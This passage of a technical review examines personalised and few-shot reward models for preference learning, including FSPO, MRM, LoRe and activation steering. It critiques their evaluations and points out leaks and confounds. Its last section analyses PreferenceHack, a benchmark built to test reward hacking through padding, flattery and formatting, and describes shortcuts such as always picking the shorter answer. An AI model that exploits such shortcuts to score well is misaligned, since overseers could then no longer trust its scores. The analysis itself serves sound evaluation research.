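where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

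The raters here are real people, unlike those in the two previous tests. PRISM contains conversations with chatbots from participants around the world, and Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 users with about six conversations each. Their version of the Reddit data uses the labellers' actual choices and has 40 users, with about 3,750 pairs each. They trained on half of the users and tested on the other half. The model adapted to each new user from half of that user's conversations in PRISM (about three), or from 50 pairs in the Reddit data. The table gives average accuracy on new users over 20 random splits. LoRe is a similar method whose weights, like PAL's, can't be negative.

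| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, first version, unchanged | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One trained model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM, first version of Skywork-Reward | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM, second version | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

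PAL did worse than a single model shared by all users in all three columns, although it had a 36-point lead on artificial preferences. MRM beat the shared model, but only slightly. Most of the other methods used the first version of Skywork-Reward, and with that version MRM's lead is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit.

Experiments that vary parts of MRM suggest that little of its accuracy comes from fitting individuals. With only one base function, a user's single weight can only scale the scores or reverse their order, so all users with positive weights get the same ranking. Yet adding a second base function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Training each user's weights separately, without the meta-learned starting point, lowered accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%. The shared starting point therefore matters more than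 the number of base functions. The examples still have some effect, since Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on new users rises with the number of examples.

The emphasis on hard-to-learn users also had a small effect. Removing it lowered average accuracy on new PRISM users by 0.4 points, and accuracy on the worst-scoring tenth of them from 37.9% to 37.2%. The worst tenth can score below chance through bad luck alone. For example, if every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test pairs, the worst tenth would score about 43%.

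### Removing the personal part

Deleting the personal weights is a direct way to check what they contribute. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, fit both, and then set all the deviations to zero. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a five-country dataset from which they took 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each.

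On Community Alignment, the existing reward model scored 64.0%, and the full model built on it was three points more accurate. Deleting the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from the shared weights. The model was then trained on 140 users and adapted to the other 60, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 preference pairs from each. Adaptation never beat the shared weights alone, and with five pairs it was 1.2 points worse because the personal deviations fitted noise.

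A null result like this could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on preferences they had planted. They created 60 artificial users who often disagreed about the same pair of responses. A user's own weights predicted 91% of that user's held-out choices, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone. When they planted two opposed tastes in the PRISM data, personal weights reached 88% and shared weights 57%. The method can therefore detect strong personal preferences of the kind it assumes, with as little data per person as PRISM provides, but it could have missed preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

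The result is compatible with MRM's small lead if most of that lead comes from better base functions and starting weights. It also makes very high accuracies on such data suspicious. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's published code, they found that it stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, complete with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the right answer by looking for brackets. After they fixed the formatting, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from. (The scores in Cai and colleagues' table are far too low for the same leak to have affected them.)

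### Preferences outside the features

No matter how the weights are learned, or from how many examples, w_u · phi(x, y) can only express preferences that are weighted sums of the features (the span of the features). Suppose that the new user in the example above cares only about humour, which neither brevity nor warmth measures. If two responses are equally brief and equally warm, their feature difference is (0, 0), and every possible w_u gives each response a 50% chance. If the funnier responses in the labelled pairs also happen to be the warmer ones, the fit puts a large weight on warmth. The model then gives a high probability to the wrong response when the warmer one is less funny, and more examples of the same kind would reinforce this error.

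A preference can also lie outside the span even when the model has the relevant feature. Somebody may like answers of about 200 words, but a weight on length can only favour longer or shorter answers. (PAL-A can represent this preference because it measures distance from an ideal point.) Requiring weights to be non-negative narrows the range further. Eldagla and colleagues found that, with one base function, LoRe scored 51% on their artificial users, while their own method, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe needed a second base function to represent people who dislike what others like. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limit for PAL, which can't adapt to a user outside the mixtures of its learned prototypes.

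Adding features lets a weighted combination express a wider range of preferences, but it also means fitting more weights from the same few examples. An alternative is to keep updating the features. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, notes that fitting a user's weights works only if the shared evaluator supplies meaningful features, and uses the preference pairs it collects to retrain part of that evaluator. By contrast, *FaST* (2025) freezes its feature scores and learns only the weights, so it cannot add features missing from its list.

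None of the tests described here deliberately includes a preference outside the span. Barreto and colleagues' held-out raters judge by the same 13 properties as the training raters, and PAL's new users follow one of the two length rules from training. Eldagla and colleagues' planted preferences are weighted sums of their method's inputs. Real users in PRISM may well have preferences that the learned features miss, but a low score for one of them can also come from inconsistent labels or too few examples.

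The closest attempt is another experiment by Barreto and colleagues, which used existing reward models in place of users. They trained on all but one of these models (there were eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second dataset), then adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples, keeping only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. The held-out model's preferences may not be a weighted sum of the features learned from the others. But all the reward models learned from human preference data and tend to agree with one another, and the experiment doesn't measure how far any of them is from such a sum.

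A cleaner test could use the 13 artificial properties by training on raters who are indifferent to one property, such as alliteration, and testing on raters who care only about that property. These raters never make labelling mistakes, so if accuracy levelled off well below 100% as the number of examples grew into the thousands, the missing feature would be the likely cause. Even in the existing experiment, where the training raters cared about all 13 properties, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points between 50 and 90 examples and was still 21 points below 100%. The learned features may therefore miss part of what even raters like those in training care about.

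## Training a model to infer preferences from examples in its prompt

When Barreto and colleagues put ten of a new rater's choices in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted that rater's other choices no better than chance. General chatbot training probably gives a model little practice at inferring one person's taste from such choices. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to do this.

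### How FSPO trains

Each training step uses the choices of one user, or of a small batch of users. The program draws a few labelled examples from the user, usually four or eight, and a different pair from the same user as the query. It writes the examples into the prompt, followed by the query's question, and adjusts the model's weights according to the loss on the query's label. When it returns to that user later, it draws a new set of examples. Training therefore minimises

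average over users u, and over examples E and query pairs from u, of loss(query pair, given E)

MAML minimises a similar average but first takes a gradient step on the examples. FSPO instead gives the network the examples as text, without an inner update, so its weights don't change for a new user.

FSPO is an implicit reward model, so its scores come from the probabilities that the language model gives to whole responses. Write π(y | x, E) for the probability of response y after question x and examples E, and π_ref for the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Let h be ln(π / π_ref) for the preferred response minus ln(π / π_ref) for the rejected one. The main version of FSPO uses a loss called IPO:

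loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at h = 5, where the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was before training. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling no matter how large h gets.

The scores are the model's own probabilities, so the same network can both score and generate responses. Most of the FSPO results evaluate the responses the model generates for a new user, and only one measures how well it predicts that user's choices.

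In an optional step, the model first writes a description of the user from the examples, then answers the question using both. The model is trained to write descriptions close in meaning to the true one, which exists because the training users are artificial and each was created from a written persona.

One published example concerns a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a travel blog, is interested in van life and likes dark humour. The model inferred from her choices that she values human connection, nature and personal growth over technology and material wealth. It then suggested that she volunteer at community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters. Singh and colleagues consider this description a good qualitative match, but it leaves out her age, where she lives and her writing, and it would fit many people.

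### When a model can ignore the examples

A model trained with examples in its prompts may still learn to ignore them. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) describe this kind of failure in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. Suppose a network must predict how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the labelled examples show its standard position. With only 50 training objects, the network can memorise their standard positions, recognise the object in the query picture and answer without using the examples. It then fails on a new object, whose standard position it can learn only from the examples.

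Yin and colleagues call this the memorisation problem. They define memorisation as complete when the model's prediction for a given query is the same whatever the examples are. Minimising the training loss does not prevent memorisation, because in the picture task the networks that memorised had lower training error than those that used the examples.

Their clearest result comes from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model had to sort characters into 20 numbered classes after seeing one example of each, so chance was 5%. Researchers usually renumber the classes at random for every task, so a model can't know a character's number without the examples. Yin and colleagues instead gave each training character a fixed number, which the model could memorise. A MAML-trained model then scored 7.8% on new characters. When they penalised the information stored in part of the weights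 to discourage memorising, accuracy rose to 83.3%, which shows that the examples had contained enough information.

Random renumbering makes the tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single rule can solve all of them. Preference tasks cannot always be made mutually exclusive, because people's preferences overlap. Where most users agree, a model can work like an ordinary reward model, ignoring the examples in its prompt, and still get most of the training labels right.

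The query can also reveal which task it belongs to. Yin and colleagues had models fit sine waves of different heights from a few points. The models did this easily until the researchers added an input that identified the wave's height during training. The models then came to rely on that input and did badly when it was random. A question about retirement could have the same effect on a reward model, since it is a clue to the age of the person asking.

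A model can use the examples in its prompt and still fail on new tasks. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) calls this "learner overfitting". For instance, a model trained on two kinds of user may learn only to identify which of the two the examples came from. Mutually exclusive tasks may not fully prevent memorisation, since *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) reports that their benefit is "short-lived".

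### Making artificial users disagree

Singh and colleagues cite the memorisation problem as a reason to design their data carefully. They created over a million preference pairs in three domains:

- **Reviews** has users who want positive or negative reviews of films and books, and users who want concise or wordy ones.
- **ELIX** ("Explain Like I'm X") asks for explanations suited to a user's education. The easy version has five levels, from elementary school to expert, and the hard version has 550 users who may know a lot about one subject and little about another.
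- **Roleplay** has general questions and 1,500 personas, built from combinations of age, gender and location. One sentence of the paper calls them "1500 real users", but they are synthetic.

Reviews comes closest to mutually exclusive tasks. If half the users want praise and half want criticism, a model that ignores the examples is right about half the time on pairs that differ in sentiment.

Users can disagree about responses only if the responses differ. Ten answers sampled from Llama 3.2 3B to the same question were nearly identical, with a mean similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. For Roleplay, Singh and colleagues therefore had a model first list several viewpoints and then write one answer from each. For a question about the weekend, the viewpoints could include visiting museums or going on a hike. With several language models writing the answers, mean similarity fell to 0.71.

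Given the persona in its prompt, a language model labelled each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The program discarded the pair if the two labels conflicted. This removes labels that depend on position, which would otherwise be a shortcut.

Short personas also led to inconsistent labels. If a description doesn't include food preferences, the labeller might choose a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o go through a set of pairs for each persona. Where the description did not settle the choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a line to the description to justify that choice. They then relabelled the data using the longer descriptions.

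To check the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and measured the entropy of its choices. Entropy is 0 if the choice never varies and 0.69 nats (a unit of information) for a coin flip. The longer descriptions reduced the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

This makes each user consistent but doesn't make users differ. If all 1,500 personas always preferred the same response, entropy would be zero and the examples would be useless. The random choices help users differ because they can't be predicted from GPT-4o's stereotypes about a 22-year-old woman from Asia. They also limit what the examples can convey, since a randomly chosen taste in films is hard to infer from choices about food.

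Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because they wanted some agreement to help the model transfer what it learned from one user to another. But when users agree more, a model that ignores the examples also does better. Singh and colleagues show how often five of the Roleplay users disagree, with rates ranging from low to high, but they give no average for all 1,500 users, so we can't tell how well a model would do on this data without the examples.

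### How much of the gain is personal?

For Roleplay, GPT-4o judged which of two answers to a question better suited a given persona. One answer came from the method under test and the other from the original Llama model, which received only the question. The figures are for held-out users and questions.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no extra training | Labelled examples | 63.2% |
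| IPO | None, most likely | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Labelled examples | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | Labelled examples | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona | Full description | 90.9% |

The IPO row matters most for interpreting the others. The paper's list of baselines omits what information IPO received, but an appendix describes IPO as "population based", in contrast to FSPO. IPO is therefore very probably a single model trained on everyone's preferences, with no examples from the user. If so, a model given no information about the user scores 22.4 points above 50%, compared with 32.6 for FSPO.

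Singh and colleagues don't report how often FSPO beats IPO head to head, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate. Odds of 0.826 to 0.174 for FSPO and 0.724 to 0.276 for IPO imply that FSPO would win about 64% of the time, or about 78% with the written description. Those margins are respectable, though much smaller than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, which is evidence that the model uses its examples. But with four examples it did no better than IPO did with none, so its whole advantage over IPO appears between four and eight. That 10.5-point gain is suspiciously large next to the 2.8-point gain between two and four.

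The written description brings FSPO within 0.6 points of the original model with the true persona. Singh and colleagues call that model's score an upper bound and conclude that FSPO effectively recovers the persona. But they compare a trained model given a guessed description with an untrained model given the true one. The IPO result shows that training alone improves the score a lot, so a trained model with the true persona might score well above 90.9%. The vague description of the travel blogger also suggests that the model recovers general tastes more than particular facts.

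In Reviews, the "trained" users had tastes that appeared in the training data. The "interpolated" users did not appear in that data and combined tastes from both axes, such as concise and negative.

| Method, with eight examples | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% |
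| FSPO with a written description | 92.3% | 84.6% |

FSPO lost about seven points on the interpolated users and led simple fine-tuning by only three. These users are mildly novel, because training had already covered each half of the combination. A reviewer who cares about plot spoilers would be a harder test.

All of these win rates measure generated text, so a model can score well by imitating the preferred responses in its prompt, without working out why the user chose them over the alternatives. On the easy version of ELIX, for example, the original model won 92.4% of comparisons with examples in its prompt and no special training, and FSPO raised this to 97.8%. If a user's preferred answers all read like a children's book, a model can write another in the same style.

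The win rates also depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgment of what a persona would like. GPT-4o helped write the personas and judged the answers, and its judging prompt came from the same procedure that produced the training labels. Some mistakes may have little effect on its verdicts. For example, one of the paper's sample reviews is suitably wordy and scathing, but it is about *The Dark Knight Rises* when the question was about *The Dark Knight*.

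The evaluation, like the training data, excluded comparisons where the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. This removes close calls and moves the win rate away from 50%. If 30% of comparisons were excluded for this reason, for example, counting them as ties would lower the win rate from 82.6% to about 73%.

### Tests with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. Each person then compared an FSPO answer with a baseline answer on 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on responses from the same dataset. In an earlier version with 25 people, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found win rates of 71.2% and 72.3%.

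The study controls well for superficial differences. The original model was instructed to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, to match FSPO, and both answers to a question offered the same number of viewpoints. The sample is also large enough to show that people preferred FSPO's answers. The paper's significance test treats every comparison as independent, although each person made several. But even if the true win rate varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error on 550 comparisons would be about 3.4 points, and FSPO's 68.2% win rate would still be far above 50%.

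The study can't show that people preferred FSPO's answers because they were personalised. Neither baseline was trained with IPO, and in the synthetic test a model trained with IPO beat the original model 72.4% of the time without any information about the user. FSPO could therefore have won 68.2% of the human comparisons by writing answers that most people like. Comparing FSPO with IPO, or with FSPO using another participant's labels, would show whether personalisation made the difference.

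FSPO may also have learned about the participants from the questions, without using the labels. It received nine more of each participant's questions than the baseline did. Singh and colleagues used each person's age group, continent and gender to choose the questions, and some Roleplay questions were specific to such traits, for example those about breast cancer screening.

The only direct test of preference prediction is in a short appendix, which uses PRISM, the dataset of real conversations that Cai and colleagues also used. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out users' choices, compared with 61.7% for IPO. The IPO figure is close to the 64.2% that Cai and colleagues got from a single model for all users. But FSPO's figure is about 18 points above their best personalised result, and Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal weights on similar data.

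A model might learn far more about a person from reading full examples than from fitting a few weights. But the appendix doesn't report how many examples FSPO received or how the pairs were divided into examples and queries. If an example and a query came from the same conversation, the same preferred response could appear in both, and the model would only have to recognise it. Because a formatting leak took LoRe to 98%, there is good reason to want those details before relying on the 82.8%.

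### How much a few labels can say

A preference label has two possible values, so a model that learns about a user only from N labels on a fixed set of pairs can distinguish at most 2^N reward functions. Four labels allow 16, eight allow 256 and nine allow 512. Distinguishing all 1,500 Roleplay personas would take at least 11 labels, and distinguishing the 8,192 possible raters in Barreto and colleagues' experiment would take at least 13.

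In practice, labels carry less information than this. If 90% of users choose the same response in a pair, the label carries about 0.47 bits instead of one. Eight such labels carry under four bits, enough to separate about 13 equally likely kinds of user. Labelling mistakes reduce the number of kinds that can be separated further. Pairs are most informative when they split users evenly and the answer to one doesn't predict the answer to another.

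A model rarely has to identify a user exactly, so the limit is less severe than it sounds. One label can be enough to tell somebody who wants short answers from somebody who wants long ones. Singh and colleagues think that using so little information can even help a model trained on synthetic users transfer to real ones. The limit also applies only to the labels. If different users answer different questions, the questions add information too.

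### The case for response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that binary labels have a deeper problem that remains even with unlimited examples. They claim that adapting in context to unseen people from such labels is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers (the kind of neural network behind modern language models), but they prove a narrower result.

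Their set-up is that of the shared-feature methods, with known features, weights θ for each person and feature differences d. Write z for the label, +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. It estimates the person's weights as

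estimated weights = Uᵀ × average of (z × d) over the examples

where U is a matrix of numbers fixed by training. Take the three pairs used earlier to fit weights for brevity and warmth. The average of z × d is (4/3, −2/3), and if U multiplies everything by 0.75, the estimate is (1, −0.5). One gradient step gave the same weights. The model can do no more than this single step, however many examples it has.

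As the number of examples grows, the average approaches the expected value of tanh(d · θ / 2) × d. Because tanh rises steeply and then flattens out below 1, it compresses strong preferences more than weak ones, and no single U can correct the estimates for both. Suppose there is one feature, and the two responses always differ by one unit of it. A person with a weight of 1 produces an average of 0.46, and a person with a weight of 4 produces 0.96. If U is about 2.16, the estimate is right for the first person but is 2.1 instead of 4 for the second. The model then predicts that the second person will choose the response with more of the feature 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

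In this example the model still ranks every pair correctly, and only its probabilities are wrong. The theorem is also about probabilities, not pairwise accuracy. But with two features, the compression can change the ranking. Suppose a person's weights are 6 for brevity and 2 for warmth, and each labelled pair differs by one unit in one feature. Compression reduces these weights to 0.995 and 0.762, so brevity seems to matter 1.3 times as much as warmth instead of three times. If one answer is a unit briefer and two units colder than the other, this person will usually prefer it, but the model predicts the opposite if U treats both features alike. A different U could correct the error for this person but would distort other people's weights.

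The theorem shows that in some populations this model gets some people's probabilities wrong, even with unlimited examples. The labels may still contain the necessary information. If the feature differences vary in every direction, two people with different weights always produce different averages, so a model that could undo the curve would recover the weights. Ordinary logistic regression does this, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats learning from binary choices alone in the same way. The frequency of a person's choices over many pairs shows the strength of their preferences as well as the direction, which is all that a single choice shows.

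Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the choice takes less time. In their version,

d · θ = ½ × (average label) / (average response time)

For a score gap of 1, the average label is 0.462 and the average time is 0.231, in arbitrary units. For a gap of 4, the average label is 0.964 and the average time is 0.1205. In both cases, half the ratio of label to time equals the score gap, so dividing by the time removes the compression and one matrix U works for everyone.

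This requires averages for each pair, which Sun and colleagues get by assuming that many annotators with identical preferences answer the same questions. A single new user can't supply those averages. If a hundred people with identical preferences did answer the same question, the strength of the preference could be estimated from their choices alone. For example, if 73% of them chose the first response, the score gap would be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Response times would still help when nearly everyone agrees, because the difference between 98% and 99% is hard to measure from a hundred choices.

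The better argument for response times is therefore that they let a model learn from fewer choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) combines choices and response times into estimates that converge quickly under the drift-diffusion model. *ResponseRank* (2025) also presents response times as a way to learn more efficiently. The paper notes that response times often correlate with score differences that models learned from binary choices alone, which would be hard to explain if those choices contained no information about preference strength.

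### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues ran their first tests on simulated people. The training population's weights came from two clusters, and the new people's weights came from a third. The researchers trained a linear-attention model and GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters.

| Pairwise accuracy (chance 50%) | Linear attention | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, familiar clusters | 93.6% | 92.5% |
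| Labels only, new cluster | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| With response times, familiar clusters | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| With response times, new cluster | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Response times improved accuracy on the new cluster by 11 and 18 points and reduced it slightly on the familiar ones. Sun and colleagues take GPT-2's similar pattern as evidence that the labels cause the problem, not the linear model's simplicity. But GPT-2 has many nonlinear layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it did worse on the new cluster than the linear model. Overfitting is at least as likely an explanation, because with only two clusters in training, a flexible network can do well by identifying which cluster a person belongs to, which doesn't help with a third. Training GPT-2 on labels from people with a much wider range of weights would help separate the two explanations.

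The other experiment used choices by 42 real people. Each option was a pair of foods, one of which the person would receive at random, and the features came from the person's earlier ratings. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 on data from most of the participants and treated a small group of the others as a new type. On this group, accuracy with labels alone was 58.1% with four examples, 62.5% with eight and 63.1% with sixteen. With response times added, it was 60.5%, 66.7% and 70.5%.

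The gain of seven points with sixteen examples is promising, though it comes from a small group of people. Accuracy with labels alone also rose with more examples, so the labels probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because Sun and colleagues give no result without examples. People generally prefer options made up of foods they have rated highly, so a model could predict many choices from the ratings alone.

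None of this conflicts with FSPO's results. Sun and colleagues mistakenly list FSPO, whose weights stay fixed, among methods that need retraining for new people. They also say that methods of this kind are biased on unseen preferences even with unlimited data, but their theorem concerns one layer of linear attention, and FSPO uses a full language model. A biased model can still be useful. Their own linear model ranked 78.3% of the new cluster's pairs correctly without response times. FSPO's held-out personas came from the same process as its training personas, so they resemble the familiar clusters more than the new one. FSPO also has only eight labels per user, while the theorem assumes unlimited data, so the shortage of labels is likely to limit it long before any such bias does.

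## Steering a model with examples, and a test built on known biases

FSPO needed training on synthetic preference data before it could learn a user's preferences from eight choices. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes a method that skips this training. It records an existing language model's internal activations on labelled examples, then inserts their averages into the model when it judges new responses.

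### From examples to a score

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. A head combines information from different positions in the text and outputs, at each position, a list of numbers called its activation.

The program first turns every labelled example into a question. The prompt contains a user's request, one or two responses, and a question such as whether the response meets the criterion. The program records each head's activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, and averages over the n examples:

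average for head j = (1/n) × sum over examples i of (activation of head j on example i)

An example's own label comes after that position, so it can't affect this activation. Labels can affect the averages only if the prompt also includes other examples with their answers, which the paper's code allows.

The next step selects the heads, and here the labels clearly matter. Each head has a probability of selection. The program draws a random set of heads, inserts their averages and checks how well the model judges some validation examples. An algorithm called REINFORCE then makes successful selections more likely. In its standard form, it changes a head's log-odds of selection by

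step size × reward × (a − p)

where p is the head's current probability and a is 1 if the program selected the head and 0 if it didn't. A head with p = 0.2 moves up in proportion to 0.8 when it takes part in a successful trial, and down in proportion to 0.2 when a trial succeeds without it. After 600 such steps, the program keeps the resulting set of heads. This is training of a sort, because it fits hundreds of on-off switches to the labels. The paper gives no number of validation examples, so a result "with 12 examples" may have used more than 12 labels.

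To judge a new response, the program inserts the stored averages at the selected heads and reads off the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". That probability is the score. (The prompts printed for the benchmarks show both responses and ask for "A" or "B" instead.)

The program inserts the same numbers for every query, so they contain no information about which of two new responses is better. The rest of the network has to determine that. The examples can therefore switch the model only to a standard it can already apply.

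### What the examples add on RewardBench

The researchers tested the method on Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench benchmark, using two models of about 7 billion parameters. They set aside the first 130 pairs in each of its four categories as examples. The reported scores imply that 2,465 test pairs remained, so the standard error is just under one percentage point at these accuracies.

| Method | Examples per category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
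|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | None | 71.97% | 57.93% |
| Language-model judge | 8, in the prompt | 74.56% | 50.71% |
| Answer probability, no steering | None | 50.06% | 49.09% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.56% | Not tested |
| Steering | 12 | 76.06% | Not tested |
| Steering | Up to 130 | 77.24% | 68.84% |

GPT-4o scored 87.63%, about ten points above the best steered model.

Steering seems to be a better way to give LLaVA examples than putting them in the prompt. With eight examples in the prompt, LLaVA's accuracy on the chat category fell from 82.89% to 43.42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because eight pairs of full-length responses made the prompt too long or too confusing for the model.

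The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights. The researchers report only one configuration, with three passes over 130 examples. They give an average of 73.51% across four categories, but the category scores average 75.44%, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

Qwen's accuracy barely depends on the number of examples. It got 1,875 test pairs right with 12 examples and 1,904 with 130, a difference of 29. Accuracy did not rise steadily in between. It was 76.67% with 20 examples, 75.98% with 40 and 76.88% with 80. The paper describes this as performance that scales with the number of examples, but if the 12-example and 130-example versions were such that one was right and the other wrong on a tenth of the pairs, chance alone would often produce a gap of about 16.

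Such a flat curve could mean that a dozen examples are enough to prompt the model to use a standard it already has, or that they are enough to teach it a new but very simple preference. On RewardBench the first explanation is much more likely, because the preferences aren't new. Ordinary chatbot training already favours correct code, helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests, and Qwen scored 71.97% as a judge without any examples.

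This could still be true even though steering raised the score for answer probabilities by 26 points or more from 50.06%. A model that answers "A" to everything also scores about 50% when the order is random, and averaging over examples with both answers could correct that kind of bias without teaching the model anything about quality.

A smaller model, granite-vision-3.1-2b, judged poorly without steering, with a best score of 53.59%. If the examples taught the model how to judge, it should have had the most to gain. Steering raised its score to only 58.17%, and its score on the reasoning category to 53.42%, barely above chance.

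Shuffling the labels on the examples would be an easy control. If accuracy stayed near 76%, the labels would be contributing very little. The 2026 conference version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports that the method is robust to noisy examples. This robustness is useful in practice, but it would also be expected if the labels hardly mattered on familiar preferences.

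The researchers suggest that steering works best for narrow, well-specified tasks such as safety, where a few examples define the task, and less well for broad ones such as mathematics. This fits a result on a multimodal version of RewardBench, where LLaVA's safety score rose from 4.90% as a judge to 81.62% with steering. But on the text version, steered Qwen did slightly worse on safety than the judge with eight examples (78.03% against 80.00%) and gained almost six points on reasoning, which includes mathematics and code.

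### PreferenceHack

RewardBench can't show whether examples teach a preference the model lacks. PreferenceHack, a benchmark introduced in the same paper, comes closer because it focuses on preferences that language models often get wrong. It tests for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what people want. Each of its six splits has 80 labelled examples and 920 test pairs, and one response in every pair has a deliberately added bias.

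In the length split, the preferred response is a person's summary of a Reddit post. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rejected summary, with instructions to be verbose and repetitive, add no new facts and use about five sentences. For the format split, GPT-4o-mini took a reply that people had rejected in an Anthropic dataset and rewrote it as a fluent but unhelpful list. For the positivity split, it rewrote a good answer to flatter the reader and contain no useful information. The other three splits apply the same biases to false image captions.

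| Method | Length | Format | Positivity | Image and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.91% | 48.04% | 92.39% | 22.35% |
| Qwen judge, no examples | 1.41% | 41.63% | 88.70% | 18.75% |
| Qwen judge, 8 examples | 8.70% | 47.39% | 87.28% | 25.40% |
| Qwen answer probability, no steering | 17.72% | 50.65% | 93.59% | 35.20% |
| Qwen, steered | 78.37% | 68.26% | 96.74% | 84.25% |
| LLaVA, steered | 49.24% | 79.89% | 90.11% | 65.70% |

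Chance is 50% throughout, with a standard error of at most 1.7 points on 920 pairs. (None of the image figures corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 920, so they may be averages or come from test sets of another size.)

The researchers conclude that steering protects a reward model against common hacks and can adapt it quickly to new ones. The most striking result is on length, where a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by 74 points.

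### Can a model pass by choosing the shorter answer?

The following analysis is independent of the paper and relies on its published scores and data-generation code.

GPT-4o was right on 36 of the 920 length pairs, whereas random guessing would have been right on about 460. It evidently could distinguish the two kinds of summary, but consistently chose the kind that the benchmark counts as wrong. Reversing all its verdicts would give an accuracy of 96.09%. Reversing the unsteered Qwen judge's verdicts would give 98.59%, 20 points better than steering achieved. A single labelled example would usually be enough to show that the verdicts needed reversing.

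The paper's main text describes the biased responses as incorrect answers that keep their factual errors, but the code for the length split has no step that introduces an error. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to summarise the same post without adding facts, so the rejected summary may well be accurate. If so, there is no error to detect, and the labels reflect a preference for short summaries over tedious ones.

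The paper reports no length statistics, but human summaries of Reddit posts are usually a sentence or two long, so a deliberately padded five-sentence version will be longer in nearly every pair. Always picking the shorter summary would therefore score close to 100% on the test and fit nearly all of the 80 examples. A model could also use authorship as a shortcut, because a person wrote every preferred summary and GPT-4o-mini wrote every rejected one.

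GPT-4o's low score is harder to interpret because the judge's prompt includes instructions to ignore length but also to consider depth and level of detail. A five-sentence summary can easily contain more of the original post than a one-line summary, so a judge following those instructions could reasonably choose it.

The paper also doesn't state whether GPT-4o was given any of the examples. If it wasn't, the paper is comparing a model given up to 80 labelled examples of the benchmark's preferences with a model given none. Qwen with eight examples in its prompt had some of that information and still scored only 8.70%, but its prompt was badly constructed. The instructions asked for an explanation followed by a verdict in single square brackets, while the examples gave only a verdict, in double brackets.

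The steering result is still much better evidence of few-shot learning than the RewardBench scores. With the same scoring method, the examples moved Qwen from 17.72% to 78.37%, against its existing preference and towards the labels. The result is weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking, however, because Qwen may have learned to prefer shorter text, less repetition or a human writing style. LLaVA's 49.24% is no evidence that it learned the preference.

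Preferring the shorter summary is reasonable when the hack is padding, since summaries should be brief. But a general reward model with the same rule would score a complete proof below a shorter, incomplete one, and the length split would not reveal the problem.

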